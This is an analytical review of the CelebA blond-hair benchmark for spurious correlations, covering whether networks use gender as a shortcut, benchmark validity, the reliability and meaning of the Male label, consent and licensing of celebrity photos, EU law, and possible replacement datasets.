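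By this measure, hair colour should be easy to learn, since hair often covers a large part of a CelebA picture. It should be less available on people with short hair, including many men. Hermann and colleagues also tested CelebA, with Attractive as the label and Smiling as the misleading attribute. As the link between the two grew stronger, their network came to depend on smiling much more than an ideal classifier would. However, attractiveness is a vague target, so the result may not apply to blond hair.

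*Reproducibility study* also tried its 98% correlation on two tasks without faces. The table adds them to the two CelebA tasks.

| Target | Misleading cue | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling | Watermark | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 55.3% | 9.2% |
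| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 38.2% |

The first three networks averaged near 50%, so they relied on the cue almost completely. Only the blond-hair network did not, which suggests that gender is hard to learn, hair colour is easy to learn, or both.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They looked at a ResNet-18's answers on CelebA test images and picked by hand a "shortcut label" that matched those answers better than the true label did. They then measured the availability of both labels on 500 training images:

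availability = gᵀ*K*g / (‖g‖² × ‖*K*‖)

Here g lists the labels as +1 or −1, and *K* is a table of how strongly a training step on one image changes the network's output for another. High availability means that the network can learn the label quickly. The shortcut label had the higher availability.

This shows that some simpler rule was easier for the network to learn than the true labels, but not that the rule was about gender. The measure also favours lopsided labels, at least early in training. Lim and colleagues start the last layer's weights at zero, and the features a ResNet passes to it are never negative, so no entry in *K* is negative at that point. The label with the highest availability would then be "not blond" for everyone. A shortcut label that marks fewer people as blond than the true label could score higher for this reason alone.

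Lim and colleagues also mapped what a small two-layer network learns fastest on CelebA. The features it learned fastest responded more to the edges of the face and the background than to the hair. These features could help the network recognise gender, but they could also reflect the outline of the hair or the lighting. The least well supported part of the case for a shortcut is therefore the claim that networks use gender because it is easier to learn.

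### How much use of gender is right on average

An ideal classifier would also use gender to some extent. Hermann and colleagues allow for this by defining shortcut bias as a difference:

shortcut bias = (the network's reliance on the easier feature) − (an ideal classifier's reliance on it)

They have not calculated this for blond hair, but a simple model gives an idea of the effect's size. Suppose the hair in each picture provides one number, which follows a bell curve around one value for blond people and around a lower value for everyone else, and that these curves are the same for men and women. If the two values are 3.18 standard deviations apart, an ideal classifier that uses gender gets 89% of blond women right, the same as the standard network in *Just Train Twice*. The table shows how three versions of the ideal classifier would do on the other groups.

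| Classifier | Blond men | Blond women | Non-blond women | Non-blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, all groups count equally | 94% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Ideal, allows for how rare blond hair is | 85% | 85% | 98% | 98% |
| Ideal, also uses gender | 65% | 89% | 97% | over 99% |
| Standard network | 47% | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In this model, using gender optimally lowers accuracy on blond men by about 20 percentage points and raises average accuracy by only half a point, from 96.4% to 96.9%. The standard network is about 17 points less accurate on blond men than the ideal classifier that uses gender, and this further gap could be shortcut bias.

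The 47% accuracy on blond men could also mean that men's hair is harder to judge, perhaps because it is shorter. If the two values were 2.7 standard deviations apart for men instead of 3.2, the ideal classifier that uses gender would also get 47% of blond men right. Counting all groups equally would then raise its accuracy on blond men to 91%, close to the best scores of current methods. So the published accuracies are compatible with a network that relies on gender no more than the ideal classifier does. But standard networks vary widely. The one Idrissi and colleagues tuned reached 79.7% on the worst group. If it judged hair equally well, that would imply it used gender less than is ideal.

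A 2025 test of a vision-language model shows that most blond men in CelebA have recognisably blond hair. *SpurLens* asked Qwen2-VL whether the person in each picture was blond, without training it on CelebA. It was right for 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, but for only 81.7% of non-blond men and 74.8% of non-blond women. Qwen2-VL seems to apply the word "blond" broadly, which makes its error rates higher for the non-blond groups. According to *SpurLens*, even people would find the hair colour ambiguous in many of the disputed pictures.

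Standard networks fail a known group of people, whether or not they rely on gender more than they should. Their average error is reasonable, but the errors are concentrated among blond men, and accuracy on everyone else doesn't help the blond men they misclassify. Critics of the shortcut interpretation still have to address this problem, but it concerns fairness and provides little evidence about shortcut learning.

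### Three criteria for a valid benchmark

Bell and colleagues take a different approach and ask whether a benchmark is useful for comparing methods. They propose three criteria:

1. Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others.
2. Different methods should get different worst-group scores.
3. The benchmark should rank methods in much the same way as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones.

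CelebA easily meets the first two criteria. A standard network's accuracy across CelebA's four groups has a standard deviation of 23.6 points, compared with 12.7 on Waterbirds. Scores also vary more between methods on CelebA.

For the third criterion, Bell and colleagues measured similarity with *K*, the log ratio of the probabilities that the reweighted and standard networks assign to the worst group's correct labels. *K* is 2.39 for CelebA. If the logarithm is natural and *K* is an average per image, as its size suggests, the reweighted network assigns the correct label about 11 times the probability that the standard network does. The factor is just under 4 for Waterbirds. *K* depends on confidence as well as the number of errors, because an image counts for more if the standard network is confidently wrong about it.

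Bell and colleagues then compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the same methods. Agreement with CelebA falls by about 0.34, on the scale of a correlation coefficient, for each unit of difference in *K*. The drop is 0.41 for Waterbirds and close to zero for the benchmarks that fail the criterion. They count CelebA as valid, but the evidence is weaker than for Waterbirds because no benchmark in the comparison has a *K* close enough to CelebA's to show that similar benchmarks agree with it. CelebA's *K* is the highest of the eleven, and the next highest is 1.35, for a set of chest X-rays.

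Rankings of methods on CelebA and Waterbirds are only mildly similar. Bell and colleagues would expect this from the difference in *K*, but it is a problem for anyone who treats both scores as measures of the same general resistance to shortcuts. A method may do well on CelebA because it handles class imbalance, which is stronger there than in Waterbirds. Sampling error is a less likely explanation, since a few points of error are small compared with the differences between methods on CelebA.

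### Whether *K* separates gender from rarity

Reweighting gives small groups more weight, so a high *K* does not by itself show that the standard network relied on gender. Bell and colleagues got almost the same results when they calculated *K* with group DRO instead, but this does not settle the question, because group DRO also gives small groups more weight.

They built another dataset to check this better. It contains pictures of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, in groups of the same sizes as those in Waterbirds, so its smallest group also has 56 training images. The continent replaces the background, but a simple classifier could identify it from the pictures no better than chance. A network can hardly use an attribute that it cannot detect, and *K* was only 0.22, compared with 1.32 for Waterbirds. *K* also fell when the researchers replaced the Waterbirds backgrounds with noise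 or plain grey, which left the group sizes unchanged. On Waterbirds, then, *K* mostly measures use of the background.

The same may be true of gender in CelebA, but these checks do not show it. Animals and plants are easy to tell apart, while blond hair shades into brown, and a network that underpredicts a rare class makes most of its mistakes on borderline cases. If blond men have shorter or darker hair than blond women, class imbalance alone would reduce accuracy more for the men, and reweighting would then improve it more for them. *K* rises with the strength of the correlation in CelebA, but Bell and colleagues kept the total number of images constant, so strengthening the correlation would normally also make blond men rarer.

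Comparing the reweighted network with one trained on balanced hair classes, instead of with a standard network, would remove much of the effect of class imbalance. *K* would probably be smaller, since Idrissi and colleagues found that class balancing alone closed part of the gap between standard training and group DRO. Covering the faces and leaving the hair visible would correspond to the grey backgrounds in Waterbirds.

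### Several correlations and noisy labels

Joshi and colleagues think that CelebA and similar datasets are too simple, because real data often have wrong labels and several spurious correlations at once, some harder to learn than others. They also argue that nearly all methods get similar worst-group scores on such datasets, but Bell and colleagues found a wide spread on CelebA. Joshi and colleagues ran their own experiments on Waterbirds and two new datasets.

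In CelebA, blond hair is correlated with long hair, wavy hair and the absence of a hat as well as with gender, but the benchmark scores only the correlation with gender. A network could miss many blond women with short hair without changing its worst-group score, as long as it did worse on blond men. Other datasets label more than one correlation. In UrbanCars, the type of car is correlated with both the background scene and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (July 2026) describes UrbanCars as much more challenging than CelebA, partly because it has two correlations.

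Joshi and colleagues built SpuCoAnimals, which has two classes of birds and two of dogs. The bird classes correlate with land or water backgrounds, and the dog classes with indoor or outdoor ones. Standard training scored 9.5% on the worst group, group DRO 36.7%, and the best method 49.1%. Methods that score within a few points of each other on CelebA may therefore still have a lot of room to improve on other datasets. However, the second correlation is not the only reason for the low scores, because these networks also started from random weights and had to sort images into four classes.

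Audits of CelebA's labels have found noise, so the complaint that such datasets lack label noise is wrong for CelebA. CelebA does not, however, have a known amount of noise that researchers can vary.

Joshi and colleagues show that even a few wrong labels can matter. They used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, where 99.5% of the images in each class had the same background colour. Changing 0.1% of the labels reduced group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 56.9%. If the changed labels were spread evenly across the classes, each class gained about one mislabelled image for every five genuine exceptions to the colour pattern. About one in six apparent exceptions was therefore wrong, and group DRO gives these small groups extra weight. CelebA's blond men are also a small group, so they are vulnerable to label errors in the same way.

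Another criticism is that methods get credit for features the network learned in pretraining. On Waterbirds, balancing the groups gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% with a pretrained network but 50.6%, no better than guessing, with one that started from random weights. This problem is probably less serious for CelebA, since the blond-hair networks in *Reproducibility study* also started from random weights and did much better than guessing.

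### Robustness or fairness

Some of the disagreement about CelebA comes from using one score for two purposes. Robustness is how well a classifier works when conditions change. To measure it, researchers would test the classifier on each of several populations where it might be used, such as one with many more blond men. They would also change the face in a picture but not the hair, to see whether the classifier's answer depends on gender. On this view, using gender is not a fault in itself if its link with blond hair holds wherever people use the classifier.

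Fairness is about whether a classifier serves men and women equally well, whatever the reason for any difference. The natural measure is the gap in accuracy between men and women with the same hair label. A classifier can be unfair by this measure even if it uses gender in the statistically ideal way and the population never changes. The table compares the standard network in *Just Train Twice* with Qwen2-VL.

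| | Standard network | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group accuracy | 47.2% (blond men) | 74.8% (non-blond women) |
| Blond people: women's accuracy minus men's | 41.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Non-blond people: men's accuracy minus women's | 4.2 points | 6.9 points |

Qwen2-VL is almost equally accurate on blond men and blond women, but its gap between non-blond men and non-blond women is larger than the standard network's. The worst-group score depends on both the size of such gaps and the overall difficulty of each group. A classifier that is right on 75% of every group would have no gap, but it would get about the same score as Qwen2-VL.

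Sagawa and colleagues introduced the benchmark with both purposes in mind. As a test of fairness, though, CelebA has low stakes. The most obvious harm is that a photo search for blond people would leave out many men. Bell and Wang contrast it with software that detects abusive comments. Minority groups are mentioned more often in abusive comments than in others, and the link may be stable, but a classifier that uses it will penalise innocent comments about those groups. Bell and Wang suggest developing methods that reduce harm directly, instead of methods that only reduce reliance on spurious features.

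A robustness test can take the labels as given, but a fairness audit would have to check whether the annotators used the same standard of "blond" for men and women.

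## What the Male label records

A fairness audit would also have to establish who counts as a man in CelebA, because all four groups depend on a yes-or-no column called Male. The labelling company's staff filled in the column from the photographs, using unpublished rules and without asking the people pictured. Park and He (2026) note in *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* that it is also unclear how the staff resolved ambiguous cases. They treat the column as a record of how people looked to others, which may differ from a person's biological sex or gender identity.

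The Male column has no value for "female", and researchers treat every image not marked Male as a picture of a woman. The column also has no value for "unclear", so the annotators had to choose even when a face was androgynous or half hidden.

Nobody outside the company knows which features the annotators went by. Park and He found that CelebA's Male label has a correlation of −0.79 with lipstick and −0.67 with heavy make-up. Its correlation with blond hair is only about −0.31. These figures don't show whether the annotators relied on make-up, because far more women than men wear it and the labels would be correlated either way.

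### How consistent the label is

Male is one of CelebA's most consistent labels. The two annotators who relabelled 1,000 images for Wu and colleagues disagreed about it 23 times, less than a quarter as often as about blond hair. CelebA's own Male labels differ in 12 of the 5,068 pairs of duplicate photographs, which gives an inconsistency score of 0.005, the lowest of the 40 attributes.

Auditors checking for wrong labels rejected 21 of 500 "male" labels (4.2%) but only one of 563 "not male" labels (0.2%). Almost all the mistakes they found therefore involved people whom CelebA marks as men but who looked like women to the auditors.

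Random slips cannot easily explain both results. The copied pairs contain 4,488 images marked Male. If 4.2% of these were slips, about 190 images would be wrong, and nearly all of them would have a correctly marked copy, so about 190 pairs would differ instead of 12. The company's annotators probably made the same decision about both copies in most of these cases. They may have recognised the celebrity, or seen clothes and hair that the auditors' cropped pictures left out.

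### Why agreement does not make it a record of gender

All these checks compare one outside judgement with another. An "error" in the audit means only that the auditors read a face differently from the company. The checks therefore measure the label's reliability, or how often repeated judgements agree, rather than its validity as a record of gender. Two people who see the same jaw, hair and make-up will usually form the same impression, whether or not the person pictured would agree with it.

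Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, compared software's judgements of people's gender with the people's own descriptions. They collected 2,450 public Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people had used for their own gender. They ran the photographs through commercial gender classifiers from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft.

| Hashtag | Average accuracy | Range across the four services |
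|---|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3% | 95.1–100% |
| #man | 97.6% | 95.4–99.4% |
| #transwoman | 87.3% | 77.4–94.3% |
| #transman | 70.5% | 61.7–76.0% |
| #agender, #genderqueer, #nonbinary | 0% | – |

The error rate for trans men was about 12 times the rate for the #man photographs. The figure in the last row is zero because the services offer only two answers, neither of which could be right for these people. Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge that the hashtags are an imperfect guide, because many trans men simply use #man.

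In one case, all of the services agreed on a wrong answer, classifying a trans man as female. The study did not test human annotators, and CelebA has no self-descriptions to check its annotators' labels against, so the error rates in the table may not apply to the Male column. They do show that a label can be about 98% accurate for most people and much less accurate for a minority.

### Criticism of binary gender labels

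*The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) examined how computer vision researchers define gender. It covered 58 papers, published in seven leading venues between 1995 and 2017, that developed gender recognition or used it to test a more general method. Of these papers, 94.8% treated gender as having exactly two values, 72.4% as unchangeable, and 60.3% as a matter of visible physical features. One group of researchers, puzzled by a face tagged as female, suspected "a man in a wig" and did not consider that the person might be transgender.

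Keyes also counted assumptions that papers made only implicitly, for example by using a dataset with two gender options and not mentioning any limitation. The percentages therefore include papers by researchers who may never have thought about the question. A CelebA paper that calls the Male column "gender" without comment would count as treating gender as binary.

Scheuerman et al. (2020) reviewed the documentation of 92 databases of face images and found 33 that labelled individual images by gender. Only four of these came with an explanation of how the labels were assigned, and only two of those four cited a source for the categories. Many creators did, however, describe lighting and camera angles at length. CelebA's lack of published rules is therefore common in the field. Scheuerman et al. doubt that a shared standard for gender labels is possible or even desirable, and ask creators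 to document their choices instead.

Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham interviewed 13 transgender people, three of whom worked in technology, for *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?* (2018). All 13 had serious concerns about software that recognises gender. Several rejected the idea that anyone can read gender from appearance, and one argued that adding more categories would not help. Most expected that being misgendered (addressed or classified as the wrong gender) by a machine would feel worse than being misgendered by a person, partly because software seems objective. The interviewees came from Facebook groups, personal contacts and community centres, and were mostly responding to imagined uses of the software, so the study is better evidence of why people object than of how many do.

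Much of this criticism concerns systems that act on a person's apparent gender, for example by controlling access to a bathroom or choosing an advertisement. A blond-hair classifier does not predict gender, but some research on the benchmark produces classifiers that do. Ghosal and Li trained one to fill in missing group labels, and *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* swapped the two labels, so that gender became the target. The criticism applies more directly to these models, even if nobody uses them outside research.

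### Why a test for shortcuts needs appearance

This criticism applies less to the hair-colour test, because an image classifier receives only pixels and can use gender identity only through what is visible. If a beard lowers the classifier's blond score, it will do so whatever the wearer's gender identity. Perceived gender is therefore closer than self-reported gender to what a classifier can exploit. Grouping by self-report could place someone whose face the classifier treats as a woman's among the men, making the test less precise.

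This reply justifies grouping people by appearance, but not using only two groups. A clean-shaven man with long hair and eye make-up and a bearded man with cropped hair both count as men, although a network that uses gendered features would probably treat them differently. IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, one of the databases Scheuerman et al. reviewed, includes a continuous gender score from 0 to 1. With such a score for CelebA, researchers could check whether accuracy on blond people falls steadily as faces look more masculine.

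The reply also assumes that the annotators judged the same visible features that a network can use. If they recognised a celebrity, their label may contain information that is not in the picture. If they used hair length as a cue, they would have marked some androgynous people with long blond hair as "not male". The remaining blond men would then have shorter hair on average, making hair length a stronger confounder.

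The reply does not extend to fairness either. Whether a classifier works equally well for men and women is a question about people's actual gender, and grouping them by appearance can give the wrong answer for anyone whose gender observers misread.

### Who falls outside the four groups

Every CelebA image has a value for Male, so every image belongs to one of the four groups. A non-binary person is counted in whichever group the annotators thought they resembled. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether a method works worse for non-binary people, or for transgender people as a group.

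If someone transitioned between two photographs, the Male labels could differ and both could accurately describe how the person looked. Liu and Guo treated such differences as wrong labels, which would count a real change as an error. Their approach fits the assumption, common in the papers Keyes read, that gender cannot change.

The effect on the worst-group score is probably small. Hamidi and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.4 million transgender Americans, about 0.4% of the population. At that rate, fewer than one of the 180 test images of blond men would show a transgender person. A method could therefore fail completely for transgender people without any visible change in its results.

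### Disputed labels among 180 blond men

Disputes about how someone looks affect more images. If people disagreed about the gender of blond men as often as Wu and colleagues' two annotators did overall, about four of the 180 images would be in dispute. A classifier that gets 160 of the 180 right has an accuracy of 88.9%. Removing the four disputed images would change that to 88.6% if it had classified them all correctly, or 90.9% if it had misclassified them all. Adding the same four images to the 2,480 blond women would change that group's accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

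The audited error rate of 4.2% could mean a much higher error rate among the "blond men", because blond hair is much more common among women. The test set has 7,715 images marked Male, so about 324 of them would show people who looked like women to the auditors. If these people were blond as often as the other women in the test set, about 66 of the 180 "blond men" would be women labeled as men.

This estimate is probably too high. One of the standard networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained classified only 45 of the 180 correctly. If it recognised nine in ten blond women, regardless of the gender CelebA gave them, the group could contain at most 50 women, and it would contain that many only if the network misclassified every man.

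Even a smaller number would affect what the score means. A wrong gender label leaves the hair label unchanged, so it wouldn't lower the score of a network that classifies hair perfectly. But it would inflate the score of a network that relies on gender, because that network would correctly classify most of the mislabelled women as blond. The standard network in *Just Train Twice* classified 85 of the 180 images correctly. If 20 of the 180 were women and it classified 18 of those correctly, it was right on 67 of the 160 actual men, or 42% instead of 47%. These errors make a gender shortcut look weaker than it is, though dark-haired men wrongly labelled blond have the opposite effect.

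### Gender, sex and presentation

Researchers describe the Male column in different terms, sometimes within one paper. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* defines the two values as "a female person" and "a male person", then calls the column the person's gender. Serianni and colleagues write of people "labeled not male" and of gender presentation, and both terms fit a judgement made by an observer. But they also call Male a protected attribute, which means a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law forbids discrimination. Park and He state that the label does not record biological sex, yet call it "perceived sex" in their analysis.

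The choice of term affects how much a result appears to prove. A score of 47% on blond men is a network's accuracy on people whom annotators saw as male and blond. Concluding that the network discriminates against men also requires assuming that appearance matches gender. It does for most people, so the conclusion may well be right, but CelebA has no data to check it.

### Alternatives in 2025 and 2026

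Some recent papers use more careful wording. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), which labels the people in a very large set of web images, uses the term "perceived gender" and warns that such labels can misgender people. It keeps two categories because a photograph rarely contains enough evidence to identify someone as non-binary, and because automatic labelling methods handle a non-binary category poorly. It also notes that human annotators chose "nonbinary" for less than 1% of the people in FACET, another labelled image dataset. Those annotators also had only appearance to go by, so the figure does not show how many of the people were non-binary.

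Better wording makes a paper's claims more accurate but doesn't change the labels. Park and He suggest using self-identified gender in future work, and some newer datasets collect it from consenting participants. For CelebA, researchers would have to search for public statements by 10,177 celebrities and, for anyone whose gender had changed, match those statements to the dates of the photographs. Self-reported labels would suit a fairness audit, but a shortcut test would still need a measure of appearance. With both, researchers could tell whether a classifier fails on men in general or mainly on people who look masculine.

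A third option is to use no gender labels in training or in choosing settings, as *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* does. But the paper still reports worst-group accuracy, which requires the Male column to divide the test images into groups.

Researchers could avoid the Male label by grouping the test images by a visible feature, such as a beard. This would test more specifically what a network reacts to, but the labels for such features are often worse than Male. In the audit by Wu and colleagues, 39% of the people labeled as bearded in CelebA had no beard, although short facial hair made some of these cases ambiguous.

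## Consent, licensing and offensive labels in celebrity face data

The people in CelebA's photographs had no say in being included, and grouping the test images by beard labels instead of gender labels would not change that. Sun and colleagues collected the pictures from the Internet. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues, who added the labels, describe asking the celebrities or the photographers for permission.

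In *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) surveyed 133 face datasets created between 1976 and 2019. The early ones came largely from photo shoots, and their creators often recorded who had agreed to take part and who owned the pictures. In 2007, Labeled Faces in the Wild used pictures from the web instead, and many later datasets did the same. Web pictures were cheaper and more varied, but they showed too many people to ask each one for consent. Photo shoots with consent fell from 100% of the data sources in the earliest period to 8.7% in the latest, according to a summary of the survey in The Hustle, a newsletter. Raji and Fried mention that some researchers responded to privacy concerns by collecting only pictures of celebrities and other public figures.

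### What the terms allow

MMLAB, the university laboratory that distributes CelebA, permits only non-commercial research. Users may not publish or pass on any portion of the dataset, though they may copy it within a single site of their organisation. MMLAB can end anyone's access. On request, it releases the identities of the people pictured. The notes in the copy on DagsHub also allow educational use.

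MMLAB adds that it does not own the images and is not responsible for their content or meaning. Liu and colleagues note in a footnote that professional photographers took the pictures, so the copyright in most of them presumably belongs to photographers, agencies or publishers. MMLAB can set conditions for using its labels but cannot give permission on the photographers' behalf. A researcher who follows all of MMLAB's terms may still need a copyright exception for research, and these exceptions differ between countries.

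The CelebA dataset page lists contacts for questions but offers no way for the people pictured to have their photographs removed. Microsoft Research let celebrities write in to be removed from MS-Celeb-1M, a larger collection of celebrity faces, but they first had to find out that they were in it.

Some researchers follow the licence terms carefully. *Diagnosing and Correcting Skin-Tone Color Casts in Ultra-Lightweight Photo Retouching Networks* (2026) tests its method on 500 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution subset of CelebA, but prints none of them because the licence restricts redistribution. Its example faces come from FFHQ, a collection of Flickr photographs, and it names the photographer and licence for each one.

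### Attractive, Chubby, Big_Nose and Pale_Skin

Several of CelebA's 40 labels are judgements about people's looks. Raji and Fried describe Chubby and Double_Chin as potentially insulting, and object to Big_Nose, Big_Lips, Narrow_Eyes and Pale_Skin as inappropriate racial characteristics. They do not report how often annotators applied these labels to each ethnic group, and CelebA has no ethnicity labels to check this with. But a nose is "big" only compared with some idea of a normal nose, and nobody outside the labelling company knows whose idea the annotators used.

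The Attractive label reflects the taste of the same unknown annotators. Liu and colleagues found that it is highly correlated with Heavy_Makeup, so a network that learns to predict Attractive may partly be detecting make-up.

The table uses the counts from Wu and colleagues' audit. The shares come from the 10,136 images in their pairs of duplicate photographs. The "guessing" column shows how many disagreements to expect if both annotators had assigned the label at random at those rates.

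| Label | Share of images marked | Disagreements in 1,000 images | Expected from guessing | Inconsistency score for copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive | 56% | 377 | 493 | 0.193 |
| Big_Nose | 31% | 286 | 431 | 0.157 |
| Chubby | 7% | 110 | 131 | 0.240 |
| Pale_Skin | 5% | 237 | 92 | 0.308 |

The two annotators disagreed about who was attractive only about a quarter less often than if they had guessed. Chubby looks more reliable mainly because so few people have the label. Their disagreement on Pale_Skin was far above the figure in the guessing column, so at least one of them must have marked 119 or more of the 1,000 people as pale, more than twice the company's rate in CelebA.

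The blond-hair benchmark needs only the Blond_Hair and Male labels, but all 40 labels come in one file. Anyone who downloads it also stores labels that judge the appearance of 10,177 people. Some experiments have also used other columns, including Double_Chin, Pale_Skin and Attractive. Researchers who run only the standard test can delete the other 38 columns without affecting any score.

### Who is pictured

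Celebrities are an unrepresentative sample of faces. In the duplicate pairs, 74% of the images are labelled Young and 5% are labelled as having grey hair. About 40% show heavy make-up. If nearly all of those show women, about seven in ten of the women are wearing it. Stylists and professional lighting can also change how hair looks. Liu and colleagues recognised that everyday pictures are different and collected 3,876 mobile-phone photographs, but used them to test face detection, not hair colour.

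Most of the people have light skin. Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023), in *Beyond Skin Tone*, measured skin colour in the 30,000 images of CelebAMask-HQ. They counted skin as light if it scored above 60 on a lightness scale from 0 (black) to 100 (white). By this measure, 74.4% of the images show light skin and 25.6% dark skin, and 6.3% show skin that is both dark and closer to yellow than to red. The measure uses pixel colour, so a light-skinned person in a dim photograph can count as dark. *Disentangling Racial Phenotypes* (2024) cites an estimate that more than 70% of the people in CelebA-HQ are White and fewer than 10% African.

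Both studies cover high-resolution subsets, which may differ from the full dataset. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026) audited CelebA and other face datasets with a network trained to recognise ten skin tones, and found that darker tones were under-represented. They also built a dataset from seven sources, including CelebA, but most of the images of people with the four darkest tones came from CASIA Face Africa and FairFace.

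The lack of variety also affects what the blond-hair test can measure. Natural blond hair is most common among people with light skin, so skin tone could be another hidden confounder. Thong and colleagues found that classifiers tend to rate people with lighter skin as more feminine, so a network could associate light skin with both women and blond hair. Researchers cannot easily check this because CelebA's only skin-tone label, Pale_Skin, is unreliable. CelebA probably contains few dark-skinned people with dyed blond hair, so a method could fail on them without much effect on its score.

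### Copies and reuse beyond the terms

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cite three datasets of images of people, or datasets and models derived from them. The three, which did not include CelebA, were Labeled Faces in the Wild, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, a collection of footage for tracking people across cameras.

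MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC were withdrawn in April 2019, but researchers kept using them. In a 20% sample of papers, Peng and colleagues counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in 2020 alone, which suggests more than 600 uses in total that year. Most of these papers used derivatives, many of which were still online. The datasets' creators had also not clearly told people to stop using them. Microsoft said only that the research challenge was over. *MS-Celeb-1M* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) described a training set of ten million images, which the file-sharing site Academic Torrents still lists.

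Licences did little to limit how people used the data. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, which was licensed for non-commercial research. Three kept that restriction, but the other 18 had licences that allow commercial use. It is unclear whether a dataset's licence applies to a model trained on it. A PyTorch representative told users that such models might be "derivative enough to be ok for commercial use", but would not give an official answer.

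*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four GitHub projects that still used MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. Interest may have faded, or the two studies may have searched differently. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) notes that dataset creators cannot enforce non-commercial terms once other people have the files.

Copies of CelebA are also easy to find. Users host one on Academic Torrents under MMLAB's name. It includes the identity file, which MMLAB releases only on request. The file gives each celebrity a number instead of a name, but it lets anyone collect all the pictures of one person. Researchers could also use it to count how many different men appear in the test set's 180 images of blond men. The University of Central Florida's *CelebA* page links to another copy on the data site Kaggle, with a reminder that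 the dataset is for non-commercial research. MMLAB's terms forbid both copies unless it gave permission.

MMLAB itself distributes one of CelebA's derivatives under nearly the same terms, on its page *CelebAMask HQ*. Matias and colleagues call their dataset "fully open-access", although some of its images come from CelebA. If they distribute those images and not just their skin-tone labels, this conflicts with MMLAB's ban on redistribution. So many copies are in circulation that the blond-hair benchmark could probably continue for years after a withdrawal. Peng and colleagues did not count models trained on CelebA, so their study cannot be used to estimate how many are in commercial use.

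### How EU law applies

Since February 2025, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping faces from the Internet. Training a hair-colour classifier on an existing dataset does not do this, and Sun and colleagues collected their pictures more than ten years before the ban.

Another ban covers systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include hair colour or gender. The Act's preamble gives sorting images by hair colour as an example of labelling that remains legal, as long as the images were lawfully acquired. AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research are exempt from the Act. A company that built a gender classifier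 into a product would not have this exemption and might have to meet the rules for high-risk systems.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, is more likely to affect research on CelebA. A photograph of a recognisable person is personal data even if the person is famous, so a European university needs a legal basis for storing the dataset, though not necessarily consent. The law relaxes some duties for research. For example, researchers need not inform everyone in a dataset if this would take a disproportionate effort. Stricter rules for biometric data cover photographs only when someone processes them with technical means that can identify people, so they apply to face recognition but not to a blond-hair classifier.

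### The case for continuing to use CelebA

Researchers have reasons to keep using CelebA. The people in it are public figures who had already appeared in widely published photographs, and most of them probably expected strangers to comment on their hair. But agreeing to be photographed at a premiere does not mean agreeing to be labeled "chubby" in a permanent research file. CelebA's lack of an opt-out is also harder to justify because Microsoft offered one for a much larger dataset.

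The blond-hair task does not identify anyone, and a leaked blond-hair classifier could do little damage. The dataset is harder to defend on these grounds, because its photographs have also been used to train face recognition systems. Sun and colleagues used them to train networks to tell 8,192 celebrities apart. Their system was then 99.15% accurate at judging whether two photographs showed the same person, close to the human score of 99.20%. Liu and colleagues trained their attribute network to recognise people before training it on attributes, and its average accuracy fell by four points without this step. The descriptions of CelebA on Academic Torrents and of CelebAMask-HQ on MMLAB's site both list face recognition as a use.

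Another paper that uses a university's existing copy of CelebA does little additional harm to the people pictured. But each new paper makes the dataset harder for the next team to avoid, because reviewers expect comparisons on the usual benchmarks.

Comparability is a better reason to keep using CelebA. Researchers have tested methods on the same 180 photographs of blond men since 2019, and a new dataset would have no such record. But the old scores depend so much on tuning that a careful comparison already requires rerunning the older methods with equal tuning, which researchers could do on another dataset.

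### Possible replacements

Some newer collections use pictures of people who agreed to take part. Meta paid 5,567 people in seven countries to record videos for Casual Conversations v2 (2023). The dataset's licence prohibits training, as Matias and colleagues point out, so researchers could use it only to test models trained on other data. Blond hair is also rare in most of the seven countries, which include India, Indonesia and Vietnam.

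Sony AI's FHIBE (2025) has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Participants gave informed consent, were paid and can withdraw. If half of them were men and 2% of those men were blond, as in CelebA's training set, FHIBE would contain about 20 blond men in roughly 100 images. That is too few for a worst-group score, and the true number may be lower because FHIBE deliberately includes people from many regions.

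A collection made for this purpose could recruit blond men directly. With 250 people in each of the four groups and one photograph per person, an accuracy of 89% in one group would have a standard error of 2.0 points, slightly smaller than CelebA's. Recruiting a thousand people would cost far more than downloading CelebA, but it would require less than a fifth as many participants as Casual Conversations v2. The organisers could ask participants their gender and have several annotators judge hair colour with the faces hidden. Researchers could use the collection to test vision-language models without training them further, but other networks would still need a training set.

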